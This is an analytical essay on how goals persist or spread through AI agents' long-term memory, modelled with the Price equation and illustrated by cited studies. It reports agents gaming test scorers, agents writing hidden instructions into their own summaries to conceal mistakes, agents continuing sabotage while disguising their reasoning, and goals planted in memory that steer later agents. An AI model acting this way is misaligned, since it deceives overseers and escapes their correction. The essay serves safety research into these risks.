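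Random retrieval is harder because an agent that gets the note on Sunday closing when it needs the one on web pages will do its job badly and then write different notes. A milder version randomizes only among notes that the search ranks about equally. This keeps the agent competent but removes only part of the selection due to retrieval. In either version, the analyst should use simulated tasks, because a random search could leave out "Never email customers without approval" just before the agent writes to customers.

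Notes that the agent writes after reading older ones are also descendants, but they combine copying with rewriting because a model wrote them. Under exact copying, the software should replace each of these notes with a word-for-word copy of its ancestor. The analyst should either keep notes with no ancestor the same in all four copies of the store or leave them out.

In a session summary, one model call both chooses what to keep and decides how to word it. To randomize only the choice, the software has to pick the entries first and then ask the model to rewrite all of them, which may produce different wording from an ordinary summary. Running ordinary retention in one step and in two would show how much the extra step matters.

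### When exact copies don't fit

Suppose ten notes of 100 tokens each have to fit into 500 tokens. A summarizer can halve every note and keep all ten. If the software copies notes exactly, only five fit and it must delete the rest. Switching off the rewriting has therefore introduced deletion that the ordinary pipeline didn't have. If the software fits in the shortest notes first, a short note like "Increase newsletter sign-ups" gains an advantage from the storage limit alone.

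The simplest solution is to raise the limit during the experiment. Exact copying then gives the agent twice as much to read as summarizing does, which could itself affect its behaviour. Adding neutral text to the summarized stores until all four stores are the same length removes that difference, but the agent's memory then contains an unusual amount of padding.

If the limit is fixed, the software can delete notes at random until the exact copies fit. Random deletion adds no selection on average, but it leaves fewer notes, so the analyst needs more stores to get a precise estimate. Using only one-line notes would also avoid the problem, but the results might not apply to long notes, which have more detail to lose.

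The two-by-two experiment shows which process changes the aim's frequency, but not whether the aim caused the copying. Both a hitchhiking aim and a searchable aim would spread under ordinary retention and exact copying. To tell them apart, the analyst can add the coin toss described earlier and run the stores with exact copying. If notes with the sign-ups line leave no more copies than notes with the neutral line, the aim was hitchhiking.

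### Is memory responsible for the behaviour?

An agent may start promoting the newsletter more often because its memory has changed or because its tasks have. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues encountered this difficulty in *Remembering More, Risking More* when they ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from an employee of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Unsafe replies accumulated faster as the crisis approached, both for the agent with memory and for one without it.

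The researchers therefore kept the test fixed and varied only the memory. They copied the memory store after every 200 interactions, gave the agent the same 40 requests with each copy, and prevented it from saving anything during the test. The agent also answered every request without memory. A violation, such as leaking private information, counted as memory-induced only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved.

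Memory-induced violations generally became more common as the store grew. In two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, systems that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30 to 50 per cent, while a system that favoured recent material mostly stayed between 10 and 20 per cent. The researchers chose requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot, so these rates don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The judge model was also too strict, and people who checked a sample agreed with only 81 of the 161 cases it had labelled memory-induced. According to Al-Tawaha and colleagues, the judge's errors raise the rates but don't depend on the size of the store, so they can't explain the upward trend.

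To test whether the order of events mattered, the researchers shuffled the history in blocks of 50 interactions, then shuffled the interactions individually. The upward trend mostly remained after both shuffles, although one system that organizes memories in a tree had far fewer violations after the full shuffle. They conclude that the accumulated content is the main cause and the order a secondary one. The same test would be useful for aims. If sign-ups notes become equally common whatever the order of the bookshop's tasks, a particular chain of notes is probably not the cause.

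Another experiment tested agents that work directly with a user's files. The researchers kept a risky note unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes around it. The risky note described a routine the agent had written down earlier, which exposed passwords or similar credentials when the agent followed it. With no added notes, none of the seven combinations of model and software exposed credentials on any of the 20 tasks. With 20,000 tokens added, each combination exposed them on two to seven tasks.

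If an aim is scored by its effect on behaviour, the whole increase in the note's effect would appear in the transmission term, even though no model had rewritten the note. Testing old and new notes among the same surrounding notes would separate this kind of increase from changes caused by rewriting.

### Lost, crowded out or out of date

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) presents AgingBench, a benchmark that divides the decline of an agent's memory into four kinds of loss. Compression loss is the share of facts no longer in memory at the end. Interference loss is the fall in accuracy on facts still in memory as similar material accumulates. Revision loss is the share of updated facts for which the agent gives an outdated version. Maintenance loss is the share of stored facts that disappear because of an event such as a change of model, compared with an otherwise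 identical run without the event.

The main tests cover 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens, and measure accuracy from session 8 onward. The table shows the first two kinds of loss for four of the ten memory systems.

| Memory system | Model | Compression loss | Interference loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 37 |
| Search over the raw history | GPT-6-luna | 0% | 37 |
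| Notes the model manages itself | GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 17 |
| Notes the model manages itself | GPT-6-luna | 9% | 3 |
| Running summary | GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 15 |
| Running summary | GPT-6-luna | 56% | 21 |
| Consolidated memory | GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 16 |
| Consolidated memory | GPT-6-luna | 97% | 17 |

The system that searches the raw history has no summarizer and loses nothing from storage, so its failures come from retrieval. A developer who saw only wrong answers might blame the summarizer for these too. A newer model didn't reduce these failures, but it helped greatly when it also managed the notes.

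Compression loss doesn't match either Price term, because deleted and altered facts both count as missing. The benchmark also tests facts such as names and numbers rather than aims.

Zhu and colleagues look for the faulty stage by replacing parts of the system with ideal versions. If the agent answers correctly once it gets the right items from its own store, retrieval was at fault. If it succeeds only with the original conversation, the fault was in what the system had stored. If it fails even then, the model didn't use the information properly. They say the results point to a likely stage but are not an exact causal decomposition.

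Their test of maintenance comes closest to changing the summarizer alone. At session 30, they replaced the model that writes the memory but kept the one that reads it. This reduced the share of stored facts retained by 24 percentage points for the running summary that GPT-6-luna had been writing, but increased it by 21 points for the notes that GPT-4o-mini had been managing. Stores that keep every item hardly changed. A newer model can lose more facts than an older one. With consolidated memory, Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 88 per cent of facts over the full 50 sessions, compared with 30 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

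## Following an aim over many rounds

In the original ten-note store, one consolidation job cut the frequency of the sign-ups aim from 0.40 to 0.30. The Price equation can't predict whether the aim will keep falling by 0.10 per round and reach zero after three more rounds. It calculates a new average from one round's copy numbers and score changes, but it doesn't provide those values for the next round. Biologists call this limitation dynamic insufficiency.

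Even a job that always treats notes the same way will produce different terms each round, because both depend on how common the aim already is. In the ten-note store, carriers left 2.25 times as many descendants as other notes, and half of the carriers' descendants lost the aim. In a large store where the aim starts at a frequency of 0.30, the same ratio and loss rate would lower the frequency only to about 0.25 in one round. Over many rounds, the frequency would level off at 0.10 rather than fall to zero.

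### Copying against loss

Forecasting requires assumptions about what stays the same. Suppose that in every round, carriers leave 1 + s copies for every one that other notes leave, and a share u of the carriers' descendants lose the aim. No other note gains it, and no new notes arrive. (Here s is the copying advantage, not the number of descendants an entry leaves without retrieval, as in the earlier formula for w.)

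If a share p of the notes carry the aim, copying produces (1 + s)p descendants of carriers for every 1 − p descendants of other notes. The total is 1 + sp, so the share that descends from carriers is (1 + s)p / (1 + sp). A share 1 − u of those keep the aim, which gives the next round's frequency:

**p′ = (1 − u)(1 + s)p / (1 + sp)**

When the aim is rare, sp is close to zero and each round multiplies the frequency by about (1 − u)(1 + s). A rare aim can therefore establish itself only if:

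**(1 − u)(1 + s) > 1**

An aim with a copying advantage of 50 per cent can persist at any loss rate below a third, but an aim with an advantage of 10 per cent can persist only if the loss rate is below about 9 per cent.

An aim that passes this test still doesn't take over the whole store. As carriers become common, they compete mostly with one another, so their advantage adds less each round while the rewriting goes on removing the aim at the same rate. Setting p′ equal to p gives the frequency at which the two balance:

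**equilibrium p = 1 − u(1 + s) / s**

Suppose the bookshop's notes with the sign-ups aim have a copying advantage of s = 0.5 and a loss rate of u = 0.2. The product (1 − u)(1 + s) is 1.2, which is above 1, so the aim persists. The share of notes carrying it settles at 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 0.40. In each round after that, copying raises the share of notes descended from carriers to 0.50, and rewriting removes the aim from a fifth of those. Selection is +0.10 and transmission is −0.10, so the share stays at 0.40.

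A developer who sees the flat count might conclude that nothing is happening and change one part of the pipeline for unrelated reasons. That change would make the results five rounds later very different.

| Change to the pipeline | Aim frequency after five rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Rewriting no longer removes the aim (u = 0) | 0.84 |
| Carriers lose their copying advantage (s = 0) | 0.13 |

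One countermeasure Redwood Research suggests is checking summary statistics, such as how often agents refer to a memory, for signs of unusual spread. In this store, that statistic could stay level until an upgrade to the summarizer allowed the aim to spread.

A second store could also stay at 0.40 with a copying advantage of only 0.05 and a loss rate of about 0.03, so that each term is around 0.01. The developer could tell the two stores apart by replacing half of the carriers in each with neutral notes, which would lower the frequency to 0.20. After five rounds, the first store would have risen to 0.29 and the second only to 0.21.

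By the same arithmetic, a new aim can build up slowly. With the first store's rates, an aim in 1 per cent of notes reaches about 5 per cent after ten rounds and 20 per cent after twenty. Redwood Research also suggests deleting long-term memory from time to time. A reset every ten rounds would stop this aim at about 5 per cent, but the agent would lose everything useful it had learned since the last reset.

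In practice, the threshold is less sharp for two reasons. First, an aim can die out by chance. If the number of aim-carrying copies each note leaves follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) with a mean of 1.2, an aim that starts in a single note still dies out about 69 per cent of the time. Second, a summarizer may write the aim into notes that lacked it. With a copying advantage of 0.1 and a loss rate of 0.2, the aim would disappear without any gain, but a gain rate of 1 per cent would keep it in about 7 per cent of notes indefinitely.

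### Do the rates stay constant?

Published retention figures allow a rough check. For Zahn and Chana's project constraints, dividing each round's figure by the previous round's gives the share of surviving constraints kept in that round.

| Round | Constraints kept so far | Share of the previous round's survivors kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 62% | 68% |
| 3 | 46% | 74% |

Someone who measured only the first round and assumed that later rounds would keep the same share would have predicted 75 per cent after three rounds, far above the actual 46 per cent. Zerhoudi and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with more surviving than the first round would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53 per cent of safety rules after one round of compression. At that rate, 4 per cent would remain after five rounds, but 10 per cent did. The last four rounds must have kept about 66 per cent each,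 on average.

Zahn and Chana's constraints probably survived the first round well because the summary had room for them. As the conversation continued, each later summary had to cover the new work as well as the old.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a smaller share of the remaining rules was lost in later rounds, which could happen even if the summarizer never changed. Suppose half of the rules have a 72 per cent chance of surviving each round, perhaps because they are short and prominent, and the other half have a 34 per cent chance. Together, 53 per cent survive one round and 10 per cent survive five, as the researchers found. Most of the second group disappears early, so the rules that remain are, on average, more likely to survive the next round. A less interesting explanation is the automatic scoring, since a rule whose key words occur elsewhere in the file may keep passing after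 the rule has gone.

The gap is even larger for the rules against cheating in Salle and colleagues' benchmark. After one compaction, 69 per cent of them were still in the summary. If every compaction kept the same share, less than 3 per cent would remain after ten, but 36 per cent did, even though the models that omit the most rules wrote most of the later summaries.

None of these curves gives s or u, because that would require comparing the rules with the rest of the store and separating deletion from rewriting. They also concern users' instructions, not goals that agents wrote for themselves. But they do show that one round is a poor basis for a forecast. An analyst should estimate s and u in several consecutive rounds, then check whether those estimates predict later rounds not used in the calculation.

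### When an aim influences the agent that writes the memory

A note about Sunday closing has little effect on what the agent writes next. A note with the aim of growing the newsletter may have a large effect, because the agent that reads it also writes the memory. The aim can then spread by two routes, which belong to different terms of the Price equation.

When the agent reads a sign-ups note and then writes new notes with the same aim, the new notes count as selection. Rewriting other notes to include the aim counts as transmission. If 40 per cent of notes carry the aim and none lose it, either route can raise that share by 0.10. Notes with the aim might leave 1.5 copies for every one left by other notes, or the agent might write the aim into one in six of the other notes.

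Limiting what the agent saves after reading its own notes would slow the first route. For the second, the developer could have a model rewrite each note without seeing the others.

The aim's influence might also grow as it becomes more common, because an agent that reads five notes about sign-ups may take the goal more seriously than one that reads a single note. The simplest model sets the copying advantage equal to the frequency, s = p. With a loss rate of 0.1, the aim grows whenever 0.9 × (1 + p) exceeds 1 + p². The two sides are equal at about p = 0.13 and p = 0.77, so an aim that starts below about 13 per cent dies out, and one that starts above that settles at about 77 per cent.

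| Starting frequency | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The aim would fade if a researcher planted it in 5 per cent of notes, but it would take over most of the store if it started at 20 per cent. A researcher who tested only the lower frequency might conclude that the aim can't spread. Planting it at several frequencies would avoid this mistake.

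In the model, the aim can't persist at any frequency if the loss rate rises above about 17 per cent, so a small change to the summarizer could make a common aim collapse. Undoing the change would not restore the aim unless something else raised its frequency above the 13 per cent threshold.

An aim could cross such a threshold if a situation led many agents to adopt it at once. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misalignment arising from what agents read may be correlated across instances. If so, an aim could first appear in a fifth of the notes in a shared store rather than in a single note.

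The nearest evidence suggests that influence doesn't rise in proportion to frequency. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so honest code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the test. Before submitting, each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' code, with labels showing whether the system had accepted each submission. One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

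| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% cheated | 9% cheated | 17% cheated |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Most of the effect came from the first example. If memory notes influenced agents in the same way, a single note would have most of the effect of many, and a rare aim would not face a threshold like the one at 13 per cent. But the table shows how often agents imitated a behaviour, not how many notes they wrote about it.

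### Why ambitious goals might spread

In 2025, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argued that some goals are especially likely to spread through long-term memory. A model might pass its audits because it adopts a harmful goal only in rare situations. But an instance that adopts a long-term goal of gaining influence has a reason to make later instances share it, and can try to do so by writing to the memory store. Notes written for that purpose would raise the goal's copying advantage, whereas the sign-ups aim spreads only if it happens to affect what the agent writes.

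Mallen adds that tests before release could miss the problem. A developer can build an artificial memory as large as the one a deployed agent will have, but may not be able to reproduce the long history of keeping and discarding notes. In an audit that covered five rounds at the bookshop's rates, the aim would rise from 1 per cent of notes to 2.4 per cent, which would be easy to overlook.

There is reason to doubt that this is happening with current models. Mallen called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example in 2025. An agent with a motive to spread a goal may also fail, because its note has to reach later agents, survive rewriting and persuade those agents to act. Later agents and human reviewers could object to an openly ambitious note, so they may delete it more often than a harmless note about newsletters.

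Another common reason for doubt has been that models plan badly over long periods and are poor at hiding what they do, but events in July 2026 weakened this argument. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to use a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together on ways to fool the test's automatic scorer, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. METR's findings show that hundreds of agents can take up a purpose nobody assigned them, but not that any of these agents had a long-term goal of gaining influence. The agents also spread their methods through a message board rather than a memory store.

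### Goals in memory files

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of the memory channel. In each of 20 scenarios, a first agent had a system prompt designed to make it pursue a harmful or unwanted goal. It lacked the tool, permission or occasion to act, but it could save notes. A second agent, with an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task, then started work with those notes in its memory.

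In 58 per cent of runs, the first agent saved the goal and the second acted on it. When the prompt described only what the first agent valued, without stating a goal or telling it to save anything, this happened in 18 per cent of runs, ranging from 4 per cent for Mistral Medium to 62 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When both agents had ordinary prompts, the second agent never took the harmful action. The researchers used an automated search to find prompts that worked, so the results show that goals can spread this way, but the rates don't measure how often they do.

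In the experiment that produced the 18 per cent result, the agent had to work out its goal from values supplied in the prompt. That goal is closer to one the agent formed itself than the rules in the experiments on users' rules are.

Das and colleagues then followed ten combinations of model and scenario through up to 100 unrelated sessions. In eight of them, the sessions added large amounts of text to the memory. In five of those eight, the goal remained about as effective after 100 sessions as at the start. The goals in the other three, which were the most harmful of the ten, lost their effect. In one case, the agent saved a warning about the note in a later session. In another, it checked the instruction against its surroundings and flagged it as suspicious. In the third, the note was buried under 59 kilobytes of unrelated text.

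These results show that aim frequency can be a poor measure of an aim's effect on behaviour. The share of notes that carry the goal must fall as unrelated notes pile up, yet in most cases the goal kept its full effect. The software loaded the whole memory into every session, so one note was enough. A keyword detector could also count the warning as another copy of the goal, because the warning mentions the goal without carrying it.

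The experiment didn't test whether aims survive compaction, because sessions could add notes but not delete them. The only evidence on that comes from incidents. In July 2026, agents in a cyber test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Das and colleagues cite this as a case in which misaligned goals persisted through compaction. They also cite reports by OpenAI that its models wrote unauthorized instructions into their own compaction summaries, including instructions to conceal mistakes. These cases show that a goal can survive compaction, but they can't be used to calculate how often that happens.

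In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on. In their main experiment on long-distance spread, two agents exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files. Any agent that had saved both the idea and directions likely to make it pass the idea on then met a new agent. The researchers created the starting texts by having a model revise the most successful ones over many generations.

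Their best texts that prompted agents to take some action spread at a nearly constant rate after a small drop early in the chain. A forecast that assumed constant rates would have worked fairly well here, because the texts included instructions to copy them word for word, which kept the loss rate low.

Texts that promoted a belief often behaved differently, and some kept spreading just as well while the belief faded. After passing through several agents, one text about the importance of American technology had become a note about depending on ordinary Linux computers. Scoring the belief would have revealed strongly negative transmission that a count of successful copies would have missed. The researchers also found some evidence that the texts adapted over longer runs, as selection favoured versions that spread better. When that happens, s and u describe only the current version of the aim,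 and later versions may have different rates.

Agents that saved the idea in a file that the software loads into the system prompt also passed it on more often, 55 per cent of the time compared with 17 per cent for those that saved it in another file. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that an idea tends to spread exponentially if each carrier meets more than 1/P other agents, where P is the chance of passing it on in one meeting. This is the same kind of threshold as (1 − u)(1 + s) > 1. Each carrier would need to meet two other agents at the 55 per cent rate and six at the 17 per cent rate.

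They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited, because harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones and some models resisted completely. A short warning in an agent's instructions also made it almost immune. The same method failed to produce a successful text for a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message.

### Behaviour inherited outside memory

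Other studies show agents picking up behaviour from records that are not memory stores. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater. In every round, each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Warnings from planted honest agents held the share to 12 per cent.

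The split of this rise between selection and transmission in the Price equation depends on how the analyst assigns ancestry. If an agent's own earlier submission is the only ancestor of its next one, every agent has one descendant per round and the whole rise is transmission. If the analyst instead treats the neighbour whose code the agent had read as the ancestor of a new cheat, much of the rise becomes selection. In an earlier experiment, every agent that cheated had written its own code, so comparing texts would not settle which ancestor to use.

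Vaid also tested whether the habit carried over to a new problem. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. In a version that resembles memory, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, and the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Most of the effect was lost in the handover, perhaps because the notes recorded little about the cheat. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

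*Inherited Goal Drift* tested whether newer models continue a mistake made by an older one. GPT-4o-mini managed a simulated fund whose assigned goal was profit, and it drifted from that goal under pressure from messages about the environment. After 30 steps, newer models that had shown almost no drift on their own took over, with access to its complete, unsummarized history. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. In a similar test in a simulated emergency room, most of the models recovered. Because the models inherited the full history, the experiment is only weak evidence of what a memory store would pass on. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

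AISI's continuation tests apply the same approach to more serious behaviour. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026), AISI placed models partway through a research task, with a history that contained the start of a sabotage attempt. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 per cent for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 never did. None of the four began sabotage without such a history.

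In 65 per cent of the cases where Mythos Preview did continue, its visible output disguised what was in its private reasoning. The figure was 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. All four models could tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so their behaviour outside the tests may differ.

These tests didn't use a memory store either. Researchers working with AISI have announced a broader version that covers several ways misaligned behaviour can spread between agents. As of 23 November 2026, it was not on AISI's list of red-team publications.
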